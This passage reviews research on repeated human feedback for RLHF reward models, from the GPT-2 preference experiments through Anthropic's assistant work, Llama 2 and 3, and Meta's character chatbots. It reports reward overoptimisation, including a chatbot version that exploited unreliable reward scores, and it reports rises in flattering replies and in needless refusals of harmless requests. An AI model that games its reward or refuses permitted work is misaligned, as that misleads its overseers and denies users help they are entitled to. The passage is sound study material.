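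For one-off feedback, every label came from the original GPT-2 policy. For renewed feedback, an initial batch came from that policy and the rest arrived during training. The number of labels required before the nth training episode, where an episode is one prompt and one answer, was

l(n) = N₀ + (N − N₀) · (1 − (1 − n/2,000,000)²)

Here N₀ is the size of the initial batch, N is the final total, and training lasted 2 million episodes. Under this formula, half of the additional labels were due by the time training was 29% complete, and three-quarters by the halfway point. If the raters fell behind, policy training paused.

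The researchers fitted the reward model once before training and 19 more times during it. They spaced these refits evenly by the number of labels, so about three-quarters of the refits, like the labels, fell in the first half of training. Each time, they discarded the old reward model and started again from the original language model with a new, random final layer, the part that turns the model's internal representation into a score. They then made a single pass over all the labels collected so far. An old error could therefore survive only if the labels supported it or the new fit repeated it. Some comparisons set two answers from the original policy against two from the current one. The researchers used these to track the policy's progress and also added them to the reward model's training data.

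To compare the finished policies, they generated answers to 1,024 prompts per task and took the majority vote of three raters on each.

| Task | Labels for each policy | Wins for the policy with renewed labels |
|---|---|---|
| Cheerful continuation | 5,000 | 50% |
| Descriptive continuation | 5,000 | 52% |
| TL;DR summaries | 60,000 | 64% |
| CNN/Daily Mail summaries | 60,000 | 65% |

With 1,024 prompts, sampling error is about 1.6 percentage points, so the style results show no clear difference. On summaries, the policy trained with renewed labels won by a wide margin. The TL;DR figure is 71% in the paper's introduction but 64% in the full results, and the paper does not explain the discrepancy. The researchers found that the TL;DR policy trained on one-off labels often wrote inaccurate summaries. OpenAI's *Fine-tuning GPT‑2 from human preferences* (2019), the blog post that accompanied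 the paper, says one-off collection "performed poorly" on summaries.

The summary results are less certain than the sampling error suggests, because separate training runs can differ considerably and human labels made repeat runs expensive. When the researchers compared two TL;DR policies that both had renewed labels, the one with 60,000 labels won only 40% of the time against the one with 30,000. Doubling the labels is unlikely to have made the policy worse. If chance differences between runs can produce a 60–40 result in the wrong direction, a 64–36 result from one pair of runs is only moderate evidence. The similar result on news articles strengthens it somewhat.

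ROUGE, an automatic measure of how much a summary overlaps with one written by a person, adds little to the comparison. On news articles, the policy with renewed labels averaged 28.7 and the one with one-off labels 25.6, but according to the paper this gap could be largely noise. On TL;DR the averages were almost the same, at 11.2 and 11.1.

Collecting labels during training also made their quality harder to control. According to OpenAI, raters typically had to answer within about 30 minutes, and the researchers often noticed drops in quality only after a run had finished. The labelling company checked raters by mixing in questions with known answers, all written by the original policy. As training changed the current policy's style, the check questions became distinguishable from the real ones. The one-off labels came through the same fast system, so speed alone does not explain why they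 did worse on summaries.

An earlier version of the project had asked for ratings from 1 to 10. The ratings drifted during training as raters adjusted to the new answers, so a 7 late in a run did not mean the same as a 7 at the start. Choosing between answers to the same prompt avoids this problem. *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* recommended that later work collect labels in separate rounds, as chat assistant developers then did.

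### Why the benefit may depend on the task

One likely factor is how far training moves the policy. The Atari and robot agents went from random movement or imitation to skilled play, with no KL penalty to keep them close to their starting policy. In the style tasks, the researchers adjusted the penalty to keep the divergence at about 10 nats for cheerful text and 6 for descriptive text, and each continuation was only about 24 tokens (words or parts of words) long. The summaries changed much more visibly. With renewed labels, the policy went from copying about 4% of its TL;DR sentences whole from the post to copying 71%, so labels on the original policy's summaries covered few examples of what the trained policy mostly wrote.

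The difficulty of the judgement probably matters as well. In the style tasks, policies trained on 5,000, 10,000 and 20,000 one-off labels performed about equally well. The paper suggests that GPT-2 needed few labels because language models can learn to recognise sentiment from a handful of examples. A reward model that has really learned to recognise cheerful text can also recognise it in new answers. Judging a summary is harder because it requires checking the summary against the source and weighing accuracy against coverage, and the policy can make new kinds of mistake as it changes. However, the style and summary tasks also differed in length, penalty and number of labels, so the experiment cannot show which difference mattered most.

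In the Atari experiments, frozen reward models failed worst in the three games that Ibarz and colleagues had added because they are hard to explore. Rewards are also rare in two of them, Montezuma's Revenge and Private Eye, so most pairs of short clips contain no reward. The annotator marks these pairs as ties, and the reward model learns little from them. In the other six games, freezing a well-trained model did not cause a comparable collapse.

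Fresh labels can also fail to help when the reward model has learned to rely on the wrong features. *Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning* (2022) describes an experiment with 50 rounds of new feedback. In each round, the researchers took ten new examples of behaviour from the current policy, compared them with one another and with the original examples, and updated both the reward model and the policy. The reward model's error on test comparisons was very low, but the policy still did poorly on the true reward.

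### The reward model's own accuracy

All three early papers judged renewed feedback mainly by the policy it produced. None reported how the reward model's accuracy on new comparisons changed from one refit to the next. Christiano and colleagues reported the agents' true reward in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (2017). In the published NIPS reviews, the first reviewer asked how closely the learned reward matched the true one, and thought the question important for extending the method to other domains. The plots by Ibarz and colleagues partly answer it, for a reward model at the end of training and the play of one agent. The GPT-2 project fitted 20 successive reward models in each run with renewed labels. Testing each one on the next batch of labels before adding that batch to the training data would have shown whether the reward models stayed accurate as the policy changed.

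*On The Fragility of Learned Reward Functions* (McKinney, Krueger and colleagues, 2023), a follow-up to the frozen-model test, showed that a policy can perform well even if its reward model is poor at training new policies. The researchers trained a simulated running robot alongside a reward model, then froze the model and used it to train new robots. Giving the original robot 8 million steps of training instead of 1 million, with the same number of comparisons, improved its performance but made the new robots worse. McKinney and colleagues suspect that the labels had become concentrated on good running, which left the reward model of little use for training a robot that could not yet run. The pattern did not clearly appear in their simpler test environments.

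One of those worlds had two rooms, with a reward for staying in the inner one. The first agent rarely visited the outer room, so few labels covered it, and the reward model sometimes scored places there too highly. Some new agents then earned almost no true reward. When McKinney and colleagues averaged five reward models, every new agent did at least as well as the first. Averaging barely changed the first agent's performance, so evaluating that agent alone would not have revealed the difference.

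Newer results are more encouraging but still mixed. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) tested a method that uses preferences to learn a correction to an existing reward function. The corrected functions generally worked for new policies, even with longer training. But in a simulated glucose-monitoring task, performance got worse when a new policy trained for much longer than the policy used during the repair. The authors recommend training new policies for the same number of steps as in the repair.

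The early experiments also provide little evidence about expert judgement. In the simulations, as in the gold-reward experiments, the same source provided both the labels and the final evaluation. In the GPT-2 experiments, the labelling service that had supplied the training labels also provided the final votes, a form of evaluation that the authors called "perilous".

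## Did reward models for chat assistants stay accurate over repeated rounds?

Two chat assistant projects published some of the measurements that the early experiments lacked. Anthropic collected new comparisons roughly every week for about five weeks, and Meta collected 14 weekly batches for Llama 2-Chat. In both projects, raters preferred the policies from later rounds. It is harder to tell whether the reward models stayed accurate, because the answers also became harder to compare.

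### Anthropic's weekly rounds

Anthropic's paper *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* attributes its reward models' poor calibration at high scores to a shortage of data. It gives three reasons why accuracy dropped when both answers in a pair scored highly: good answers take more skill to tell apart, the training data contained few of them, and their scores tend to be similar, which makes the choice closer. Fresh labels directly address only the shortage of examples.

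To address this, the researchers trained the best policy they could and had crowdworkers talk to it. Because the policy was trained to score highly, its answers should fall in the high-score range, where labels were scarce. In each round, the researchers added the crowdworkers' choices to the existing comparisons and trained new reward models and policies from scratch on the combined data.

Reinforcement learning makes a policy's answers more alike, so the researchers gave crowdworkers several versions of the policy at once, some from different points in a training run and some from different rounds, and had them compare the answers. These comparisons also showed which versions people preferred.

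By the end, the researchers had helpfulness comparisons from three sources. The base data came from the 52-billion-parameter starting model. For the rejection-sampling data, that model usually wrote 16 answers, and an early reward model picked the one to show. The online data came from the policies trained in the weekly rounds. They trained the final reward model on all three sources and tested it on held-out pairs from each.

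| Source of the answers | Helpfulness comparisons | Accuracy of the final reward model |
|---|---|---|
| Base | 44,000 | 74% |
| Rejection sampling | 52,000 | 70% |
| Online | 22,000 | 67% |

### Why accuracy fell from 74% to 67%

The researchers concluded that accuracy dropped because better answers are harder to tell apart, though the table could also mean that the reward model judged the newest answers less well. Under the Bradley-Terry formula, the researchers' explanation could account for the whole drop. Even a reward model that gives the exact probability of every choice is wrong whenever a person makes the less likely one. If all pairs had the same true difference in score, a perfect model would be right 74% of the time at a difference of 1.05 and 67% of the time at 0.71, so the difference would only have to shrink by about a third to produce the drop.

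Chance is an unlikely explanation. If the researchers held out 5% of the online comparisons, as in their standard split of the older data, the 67% comes from about 1,100 pairs and has a standard error of 1.4 percentage points. The small amount of online training data may have contributed, but doubling the number of comparisons in the older helpfulness data raised accuracy by only about one point.

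Measuring how often crowdworkers agree on the same pairs, as Stiennon and colleagues did for summaries, would help show whether the pairs got harder or the reward model got worse. Checking the model's calibration would also help. If it gives its preferred answers an average probability of 67% and is right 67% of the time, the pairs are close. If it gives them 80% and is still right only 67% of the time, it is making mistakes about the new answers.

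The three published figures all come from the final reward model, so they show how its accuracy differs between kinds of answers, not how accuracy changed from round to round. The most direct test of the weekly rounds would be to run the earlier reward models on the online pairs. If a model fitted only to base data scored 60% where the final one scored 67%, the newer data would have added seven percentage points, whereas equal scores would mean it had not improved accuracy on those pairs.

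### The same number of comparisons from newer policies

Crowdworkers clearly preferred the policy from the weekly rounds to one trained without online data. But the online policy's reward model was trained on about 20% more comparisons and could process longer conversations, and its reinforcement learning used better settings. The researchers therefore ran a controlled experiment with two datasets of equal size, one with the 44,000 base comparisons and the other with about 15,000 comparisons from each of the three sources. They trained a reward model on each dataset and a policy against each reward model, with identical settings and only helpfulness data. Crowdworkers clearly preferred the policy trained on the mixture.

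This is the best evidence in the paper that newer comparisons are more useful than the same number of old ones. It does not show how much of the gain came from the weekly rounds, since a third of the mixture was rejection-sampling data. Those answers came from the starting model, but they were better than its usual answers because a reward model had selected them. A third dataset, with only base and rejection-sampling comparisons, would have separated the two effects.

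The prompts differed too, because each policy trained on the prompts from its own comparisons, plus some written by a language model. The crowdworkers also changed during the project, and the researchers thought their quality had probably improved, so later labels might have been better regardless of which policy wrote the answers. The experiment compared only one pair of training runs, and the GPT-2 experiments had shown how much two runs can differ by chance.

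### Crowdworkers saw a smaller gain than the reward model predicted

The researchers also checked whether the policy improved as much as the reward model predicted. Crowdworkers chatted with two saved versions of the policy at once and chose between their answers at every turn. The researchers calculated Elo scores, the ratings used in chess, from these choices. A one-point difference in reward corresponds to about 174 Elo points, so they could compare the predicted and actual gains. The policy improved significantly during training, but significantly less than the reward model had predicted.

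The reward models were well calibrated or slightly underconfident on held-out pairs, so tests on those pairs did not reveal the overestimate. It appeared only after a policy had trained against the scores.

An appendix to *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* considers three causes. The first is that the conversations differed. The score tracked during training came from a single reply that the policy added to the end of a conversation other models had produced. In the crowdworker test, the versions being compared wrote all the assistant's replies, so they could take the conversation in a new direction.

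The second possible cause is that preferences may not add up the way scores do. If version A beats B by 2 points and B beats C by 2, A is 4 points ahead of C, which implies that people will choose A over C 98% of the time. The real preference for A over C may be weaker, even if the predictions for A over B and B over C are right. The third possible cause is that the reward model overrated the policy's answers.

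To see how much the conversations mattered, the researchers ran the reward model on the exchanges from the crowdworker test. The difference in conversations explained a significant part of the discrepancy. They then counted the higher-scoring response in each pair as the winner, whatever the margin, and calculated Elo ratings from those wins. This made little difference. The remaining discrepancy was disagreement between the reward model's scores and the crowdworkers' choices about which response in the same pair was better.

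Part of the problem was that the prompts used to measure progress did not resemble real use, and new labels on answers do not fix that by themselves. The rest is to be expected, because each round collects labels before it trains the new policy. The final reward model was therefore trained on labels for earlier policies' answers, but none for answers from the policy that was then trained against it. Another round could add those labels, but it would also produce a new policy whose answers had no labels.

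### Fourteen batches of comparisons for Llama 2

Meta ran the loop on a much larger scale. *Llama 2* (Touvron and colleagues, 2023) reports 1.4 million comparisons collected in 14 weekly batches, which grew from about 5,600 comparisons to 249,000. Raters wrote a prompt, chose between two answers from different versions of the model, and marked how strongly they preferred their choice. Separate reward models scored helpfulness and safety. The researchers trained five successive versions of the policy, RLHF-V1 to RLHF-V5. Before training each new version, they collected comparisons of answers from the latest existing one.

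"Llama 2: Open Foundation and Fine-Tuned Chat Models" gives distribution shift as the reason, stating that reward model accuracy "can quickly degrade if not exposed to this new sample distribution". It cites earlier research for this claim and does not report a test of whether accuracy fell when new batches were withheld.

Touvron and colleagues did measure how accuracy changed as they added batches to the training data. Accuracy rose and had not levelled off by the end, and larger reward models did better than smaller ones given similar data. The reward models kept learning, but this result does not separate the effect of newer comparisons from the effect of having more of them. The first seven batches supplied 20% of the total, so a model trained through week 14 had about five times as much of Meta's data as one that stopped at week 7. Training one model on early comparisons and another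 on the same number of late ones, then testing both on the last batch, would have isolated the benefit of newer comparisons.

The researchers held out 1,000 comparisons from each batch for testing. The final reward models' accuracy on these comparisons depended heavily on how clear the rater's preference was.

| How the rater described the chosen answer | Helpfulness model | Safety model |
|---|---|---|
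| Significantly better | 80.7% | 94.3% |
| Better | 67.5% | 76.3% |
| Slightly better | 60.9% | 65.7% |
| Negligibly better, or unsure | 54.7% | 55.3% |
| All pairs | 63.2% | 64.5% |

Each column gives a model's accuracy on its own kind of test data. The overall figure of 63% is low partly because it includes many pairs on which the raters barely had a preference. Meta's helpfulness model scored 72% on Anthropic's helpfulness data, from which Anthropic had removed the weakest preferences.

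The share of near-ties in Meta's data grew sharply over the 14 batches, while the share of strong preferences fell. Touvron and colleagues attribute this to the improving policy, which more often produced two equally good answers. Such a shift can lower overall accuracy even if the reward model's accuracy on each type of pair stays the same. Suppose an early batch has 40% of its pairs in the clearest category and 30%, 20% and 10% in the progressively less clear ones, and a later batch reverses these shares. With the helpfulness model's accuracies from the table, overall accuracy falls from 70% to 62%, slightly more than the drop between Anthropic's base and online data.

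Comparing accuracy within each category would remove much of this effect, but not all of it, because raters who have become used to good answers might mean something different by "significantly better". The later batches were also harder because Meta asked raters to begin with fairly simple prompts and move on to more complex ones.

### Checks on Llama 2's scores

Meta also compared the reward scores with direct ratings of quality. Three annotators rated each answer in a test set from 1 to 7, and the average reward score rose with the average rating for both helpfulness and safety. Touvron and colleagues call the reward models well calibrated on this basis, but this is a looser standard than calibration of pairwise probabilities, which would require annotators to prefer the higher-scoring answer about 73% of the time when two scores differ by one point. They also did not report the results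 separately for each version of the policy, which would have shown whether the relationship weakened as training continued.

To check for overoptimisation, the researchers also scored the policies with a more general reward model trained on public preference data. Its scores had not diverged from those of the main reward models. The researchers suggested that the repeated updates might have prevented divergence, but they had no run without updates for comparison. The check was also only partly independent, because the main reward models had trained on some of the same public data.

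The final results differed noticeably depending on the judge. With Meta's own reward models as judge, Llama 2-Chat had overtaken ChatGPT on both helpfulness and safety by the third RLHF version. With GPT-4 as judge, the latest version's advantage was smaller, though it still won more than 60% of comparisons. In a separate test on about 4,000 helpfulness prompts, human evaluators chose the largest Llama 2-Chat model 36% of the time and called 31.5% of comparisons ties, which leaves 32.5% for ChatGPT. The prompts differed between these tests, so the figures do not measure the reward models' error exactly, but they fit the pattern at Anthropic, where the model that supplied the training reward gave more favourable ratings than people did.

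Touvron and colleagues read the answers and found that the third RLHF version of their model was worse than earlier ones at writing rhyming poems, although the model had kept improving overall. The third version had trained only on answers from the version before it, so they began including the best answers from all earlier versions. They say this fixed the problem, but they published no figures.

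### The same raters teach and judge

The two projects show that repeated feedback can work on a practical scale. Reward models fitted to successive batches remained useful for at least several rounds, and the policies trained against them kept improving by the raters' standards. Anthropic's controlled experiment also shows that the gain does not depend only on having more labels. Neither project published how accurate each reward model was on the next batch before training on that batch, so their results don't show whether repeated feedback kept accuracy steady or only slowed its decline.

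They also cannot show that the reward models stayed close to expert judgement. At Anthropic, crowdworkers supplied the training comparisons, the held-out comparisons and the final choices between policies. If they liked confident answers with broken links, the reward model could learn this preference, predict the held-out comparisons accurately and produce a policy that won the final comparison. Crowdworkers also preferred the online assistant's answers to those of professional writers about 57% of the time, though the researchers advised caution in interpreting this result. A panel of specialists might have chosen differently.

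Meta's evidence has a similar limit. It measured accuracy on held-out labels from the same raters who provided the training data, and annotators also gave the 1-to-7 ratings. Meta used GPT-4 as a judge from outside that group, but a language model is not an expert grader either.

### What laboratories have published since 2023

Later developers continued to use repeated feedback. *InternLM2 Technical Report* (2024) describes a fast and a slow way of updating a reward model. In the fast method, when the developers noticed the policy exploiting a flaw, they collected comparisons targeted at correcting it. In the slow method, for which they cited Anthropic's work as the precedent, they collected comparisons of answers from their newest and most capable models to make high scores reliable. The fast method can fix a flaw before a full new dataset is ready, but only if somebody has noticed the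 flaw.

*The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) reports that Meta used six rounds for its next generation of models. In each round, Meta collected new comparisons between answers from different models, and it made the prompts more complex as the policy improved. It trained the reward model on all the comparisons so far, but trained the policy by direct preference optimisation, mainly on the latest batches. New labels could therefore influence the policy without passing through the reward model. Meta still used the reward model to choose the best of 10 to 30 answers for an earlier stage of training.

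For both purposes, Meta kept only pairs in which the rater called one answer "better" or "significantly better". This removes noisy labels, but it also removes evidence that two answers are about equally good. If Meta filtered the test data the same way, accuracy would look higher than Llama 2's even if the reward model were no better. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* gives the share of comparisons in each category, such as 82% for general English, but not the total number. Its account of the reward model and the six rounds gives no accuracy figures by round.

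Other laboratories had already stopped giving such detail. In *Decoding Alignment*, Chalkidis (2025) examined public documents on six families of models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and Alibaba, up to GPT-5, Claude 4 and Llama 4. Most of the information about human feedback came from the InstructGPT, Anthropic and Llama 2 papers of 2022 and 2023. OpenAI wrote that it had collected more comparisons for GPT-4 but did not say how many. Anthropic mentioned adding human feedback in other languages for Claude 2, also without numbers. Chalkidis found no figures for the volume of preference data for Google's Gemini and Gemma or Alibaba's Qwen. One exception to this lack of detail is Meta's work on social chatbots, which covers fifteen generations of models, only some of them deployed.

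Meta released no technical report for Llama 4, and Google was significantly late with the one for Gemini 2.5, according to Stanford HAI's *Transparency in AI is on the Decline*. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), an annual assessment of AI developers, found that training data was among the subjects on which companies disclosed least. Without published figures, outsiders cannot tell whether the pattern from 2022 and 2023 still holds for newer systems, though laboratories may still be collecting human comparisons and measuring their reward models.

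*Apple Intelligence Foundation Language Models* (2025) reports that, in random samples of Apple's preference data, human graders disagreed on about 20–30% of the data, usually where the prompts were subjective, difficult or obscure. If two graders disagree on 25% of pairs, the best possible accuracy at predicting one grader's choice is between 75% and 85%. It is 75% if graders choose at random on half the pairs and all agree on the rest, and 85% if the disagreement is spread evenly across all pairs.

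Open projects have often replaced fresh human labels with cheaper methods. *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025) describes a widely available family of reward models whose developers refined the training data over eight iterations. People carefully checked some labels, and language models used these to guide the labelling of many more. After each iteration, the developers looked for new examples similar to those the reward model had got wrong or been unsure about. This resembles the feedback loop, but the answers came from more than 40 public sources, not from a policy training against the reward model. The iterations could correct bad labels and fill gaps in the public data, but could not show how a new policy might exploit the scores.

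*Rufus-Air* (2026), an open training recipe, uses one of these Skywork reward models with no new human labels. The reward model stays fixed while it scores new answers from the policy. Rufus-Air's developers acknowledge that learned rewards are vulnerable to exploitation and drift. They therefore put this training stage last, which limits how long the policy can train against the scores, and subtract a penalty for length. The penalty counters one known bias, and the short training period reduces the damage from unknown ones, but neither gives the reward model information about what people think of the new answers.

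## What did fifteen versions of a deployed chatbot show?

Researchers at Meta have published each reward model's accuracy on batches it had not yet trained on, a measurement missing from the Anthropic and Llama 2 projects. The reward models were for chatbots that play characters on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. Using a process they call CharacterFlywheel, the researchers started from the 70-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.1 and made fifteen versions of the chatbot between January 2024 and April 2025, seven before the public launch and eight after it.

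The later versions ran in AI Studio, which Meta began rolling out in the US on 29 July 2024 (Meta, 2024). It let anyone design a character by choosing its name, personality and tone. Since August 2026, people have been unable to create or edit characters there, though existing ones remain active.

### From one version to the next

To start each cycle after the launch, the researchers sampled conversations that users and internal testers had with the deployed version, and removed unsafe material and identifying details. Annotators then chose between replies. In static comparisons the conversation was fixed, while in interactive ones the annotator chatted with the models and picked the better of two replies at every turn. The researchers added these choices to the earlier ones and trained new reward models. The pointwise model scores each reply on its own, and the pairwise model compares two.

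The scores affected the policy in two ways. First, one of several candidate models wrote multiple replies to each prompt, and if the highest-scoring reply passed a threshold, the policy was trained to imitate it. Second, after a light round of DPO for urgent fixes, the policy was trained by reinforcement learning on its own replies. Training used single replies to fixed conversations, so the policy did not learn from how a whole conversation turned out.

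For reinforcement learning, the researchers chose the prompts on which the scores of different replies varied most. Using the prompts with the lowest average scores had seemed natural at first, but longer conversations scored lower regardless of quality, and this rule brought in four times too many role-play and romantic conversations. Annotators only compare replies to the same prompt, so training doesn't require the reward model to score different prompts on the same scale.

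Finally, the researchers ran an A/B test. For seven days, a random group of users got the new version and another kept the current one, typically with 10% of traffic in each group. They measured engagement breadth (how regularly people used the chatbot during the week) and engagement depth (total activity per person among those who used it).

### A reward model a month later

Between September and December 2024, the researchers trained four successive pointwise reward models and tested each on four batches of comparisons. Each cell below gives the percentage accuracy on static comparisons, then on interactive ones.

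| Reward model's latest data | September batch | October batch | November batch | December batch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 23 September | 72.5 / 60.8 | 57.2 / 50.3 | 55.8 / 50.0 | 57.5 / 51.3 |
| 18 October | 71.5 / 63.4 | 72.1 / 64.4 | 55.7 / 51.0 | 55.5 / 52.1 |
| 18 November | 73.2 / 64.5 | 74.3 / 62.4 | 72.5 / 62.8 | 61.9 / 54.6 |
| 29 December | 74.2 / 64.4 | 73.5 / 63.1 | 75.4 / 64.8 | 74.2 / 66.9 |

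The September model got 72.5% of its own batch of static comparisons right but 57.2% of the batch dated 25 days later, losing about two-thirds of its advantage over chance. On interactive comparisons, it lost practically all of that advantage.

It was unclear whether Anthropic's drop from 74% to 67% came from a worse reward model or harder pairs. Here, the September model did poorly on the October batch mainly because it lacked labels of the kind that batch contained. Harder pairs cannot be the main cause, because the October model scored 72.1% on the same batch. Adding October's labels raised accuracy by 15 points on October's comparisons but left it about the same on September's static comparisons, so more data in general does not explain the improvement either.

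The drop was also sudden. The September model scored about the same on all three later batches, whereas December's should have been the hardest if the policy had moved steadily away from the September data. Refitting the model on one batch also did little to prepare it for the next. Accuracy on November's static comparisons was 55.8% without October's labels and 55.7% with them. November's labels raised accuracy on December's comparisons from 55.5% to 61.9%, still far below the 74.2% reached after December's own labels were added.

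A reward model's accuracy on batches it has not seen matters more for the training loop than its accuracy on its own batch, because each refitted model has to score the next policy's replies. The researchers also report accuracy on all the data pooled together, which rose from 65.2% to 74.6% on static comparisons. The pooled figure overstates the September model's accuracy on new data, because that model had already trained on much of the pool.

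The chatbot improved despite such poor guidance, perhaps because the scores are most reliable early in training, when the policy's replies still resemble the latest batch. Another plausible reason is that annotators often choose between two decent replies, whereas training also requires the reward model to reject bad ones, which is easier. The researchers tested neither explanation.

The reward models kept their accuracy on older comparisons when they were refit with new ones. After three more batches, accuracy on the September batch had risen slightly, from 72.5% to 74.2% on static comparisons and from 60.8% to 64.4% on interactive ones. The researchers credit their annotation guidelines, which they tried to keep consistent so that new labels would not contradict old ones.

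### One annotator or three

No reward model got more than 67% of interactive comparisons right, even on its own batch. Some of that shortfall comes from noise in the labels. In a separate experiment with pairs from user traffic, three annotators independently judged each pair. The researchers then trained reward models on three versions of the data: only the unanimous pairs, all the labels including conflicting ones, and one random label per pair.

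The measured gains from training were larger on pairs where all three annotators agreed than when the models were tested against one random label per pair. On random labels, the starting pointwise model scored 59.0% and the trained ones scored between 58.9% and 60.2%. On unanimous pairs, the starting model scored 66.8% and the trained ones about 71%. Pairwise models showed the same pattern, with gains of around two points on random labels and more than five on unanimous pairs.

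Part of this is arithmetic. If half the pairs are unanimous and the other half are close to a toss-up, a four-point gain on the unanimous half is only a two-point gain overall. A team that tests with single labels could therefore miss a real improvement or decline in its reward model.

The choice of training data hardly mattered. Pointwise models trained on the three versions scored within half a point of one another on the unanimous pairs. This suggests that extra annotators are more useful for testing a reward model than for training it. The researchers caution that engagement is subjective and that tasks requiring factual precision may need stricter agreement.

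### What else changed between batches

Changes to the product may also have contributed to the drop in accuracy, alongside the policy's new way of writing. Version 9, released on 11 September, could generate pictures on request. Version 10, released on 30 September, could also send them without being asked. The September model's last labels date from a week before version 10, so it could have learned little about replies with unrequested pictures. The timing fits the first sharp drop, but no experiment tested the connection.

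The mix of languages may also have contributed. The chatbot often answered Hindi prompts in English, and the reward model itself favoured those English replies. The researchers collected extra comparisons to correct this and added examples from live failures to the policy's training data. The rate of replies in the wrong language then fell from 75% to 1.5%. If few test pairs are in Hindi, a reward model can have a fault like this for a long time without losing measured accuracy, and then lose accuracy when more Hindi speakers start using the chatbot.

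*When Both Sides Adapt* (2026) points out that users also adjust to the chatbot, so their prompts depend on how earlier versions answered them. If a chatbot is bad at telling stories, people stop asking for them. A later version may bring those requests back or attract different ones, and the next batch of comparisons will then contain new prompts as well as new answers.

Each model's score on its own batch may also be slightly inflated. If training and test pairs were drawn at random from the same batch, they could share annotators, characters or even conversations. To separate these possible causes, the researchers could have had the September and October policies answer the same prompts and asked the same annotators to compare the replies from each policy.

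They did run one experiment on the age of the prompts. Starting from the same saved model, they used reinforcement learning to train one policy on prompts from the latest version's traffic and another on prompts from earlier versions. In an A/B test, the policy trained on recent prompts had 10.6% more engagement depth and 1.6% more breadth. Each prompt is an unfinished conversation that includes the chatbot's earlier replies, so the policy trained on older prompts practised continuing conversations that an older chatbot had begun.

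This is good evidence that recent material helps, but it doesn't test whether fresh labels help, because the experiment varied the prompts and not the human judgements. The reward model may also have been more accurate on recent conversations, in which case better prompts and more accurate scores would both have contributed to the gain. With only one pair of training runs, some of the difference could be chance.

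### Version 12

Besides accuracy, the researchers tracked how often the reward model scored a new version's reply above the old version's reply to the same prompt. They calculated this reward-model win rate separately for user traffic and internal traffic.

For versions 2 to 7, before launch, annotators preferred the new version to the previous one 50.2% to 52.5% of the time, while the reward model preferred it 53.6% to 57.6% of the time. The reward model's win rate counts even the smallest difference in score as a win, whereas people choose almost at random between near-equal replies, so this gap does not prove that the scores were wrong. The published results contain no human win rates for the versions after launch, and the A/B tests are the main check on the reward model for those versions.

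| Version | Win rate, user traffic | Win rate, internal traffic | Change in breadth | Change in depth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 52.2% | 49.7% | −0.4% | +3.5% |
| 9 | 53.6% | 59.4% | +1.7% | +1.4% |
| 10 | 63.7% | 65.8% | +2.1% | +3.8% |
| 11 | 66.5% | 63.7% | +4.5% | +18.2% |
| 12 | 70.7% | 43.7% | +0.1% | −2.9% |
| 13 | 58.8% | 57.3% | +2.1% | +19.4% |
| 14 | 68.1% | 57.3% | +8.8% | +11.2% |
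| 15 | 55.7% | 50.3% | +0.4% | +5.0% |

Version 12, released in November 2024, had the highest win rate in the series on user traffic and the lowest on internal traffic. In the A/B test, breadth did not change and depth fell by 2.9% (95% confidence interval about −5.6% to −0.2%). The researchers concluded that the policy had moved into regions where the reward model was unreliable, which is overoptimisation. The team refitted its reward models on new comparisons about once a month, but training could still push the policy too far towards the latest scores.

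The visible symptom the researchers describe was a sharp rise in replies with emoji at versions 11 and 12, which made the chatbot seem formulaic. They responded by changing the annotation guidelines and the mix of training data. In their detailed results, however, the share of replies with emoji fell from 20.2% at version 10 to 15.9% at version 11 and 16.7% at version 12. The rise may have occurred on a different set of prompts. Because the guidelines changed, annotators in December also worked to a slightly different standard from those in September, which is another possible reason for the difference between batches.

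The emoji came from the training prompts as well as the reward model. In one experiment, the researchers deleted every emoji from the replies before the reward model scored them, so adding emoji could not raise the policy's reward. The average number of emoji per reply still rose from 0.2 to 0.48 over 120 training steps. Language models copy the style of the conversation so far, and the conversations in the training prompts already contained emoji. Relabelling would not fix this, so the researchers also began cleaning the prompts.

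After version 12, the developers decided to keep the reward-model win rate below 65%, ideally near 60%, and to treat a large gap between user and internal traffic as a warning. Engagement recovered in versions 13 to 15. If version 13 was tested against version 12, about 3 points of its 19.4% gain in depth only made up for what version 12 had lost, and the rest was new.

The 65% ceiling has less support than the recovery suggests. The researchers write that versions 13 to 15 kept to it, but version 14 reached 68.1% on user traffic in their own figures, and it had the largest gain in breadth of any version. Version 11 was also above 65% and did well. The gap between the two win rates better distinguishes version 12, the one clear failure, from the rest. It was 27 points for version 12, 11 for version 14 and no more than 6 for any other version. Still, with only one clear failure, any such rule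 is a guess that needs testing on future versions.

The episode also discouraged the researchers from training directly on users' reactions. They had built models that predicted whether a user would give a thumbs-up or continue the conversation. But people often gave a thumbs-up while saying goodbye, when the chatbot was flattering them, so the researchers used these predictions only to help rank candidate replies.

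### Does the process correct itself?

Bad side effects usually disappeared within a few versions, so the researchers describe their process as self-correcting. Needless refusals of harmless requests, for example, rose from 17% to 29% of replies to internal prompts at version 5 and were down to about 15% by version 15. People made these corrections, though, by tracking a long list of measures, noticing when one went wrong, and changing the guidelines, the data or the training method. They also wrote a program that removed overused phrases such as "OMG" from the training data.

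Repeated feedback did not correct declines that the team had no particular reason to fix. On MBPP, a set of basic programming problems, the original Llama model scored 86.0%, version 7 scored 66.6% and version 14 scored 55.8%. This hardly matters for a chatbot that plays characters, and the researchers had accepted some loss of general ability. But it shows that a skill can keep declining through many rounds of fresh feedback when annotators are judging something else, even if the developers are measuring that skill.

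The engagement figures are also a rough guide to the quality of the reward models. On each of the two measures, five of the eight versions after launch had a statistically significant gain. But in a test against a text-only chatbot, picture generation alone added 1.7% to breadth, which is version 9's entire gain. Pictures that users had not asked for were the main reason for version 10's gain. The researchers acknowledge that not all of the long-term growth in engagement came from better models. Changes in users' habits can also distort the weekly tests. According to *When Both Sides Adapt*, a model can raise its average by leading people towards prompts it handles well, without answering any given prompt better.

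### Engagement and what is good for people

The whole project aimed at engagement. The researchers mention domain experts among the people who chatted with the models, but the annotators mainly judged how engaging a reply was. They also marked replies that broke a character's instructions. The share of such replies, as judged by a language model, fell from 26.6% in version 2 to 5.8% in version 8. None of the results show whether the chatbot's replies became more accurate or its advice more sensible.

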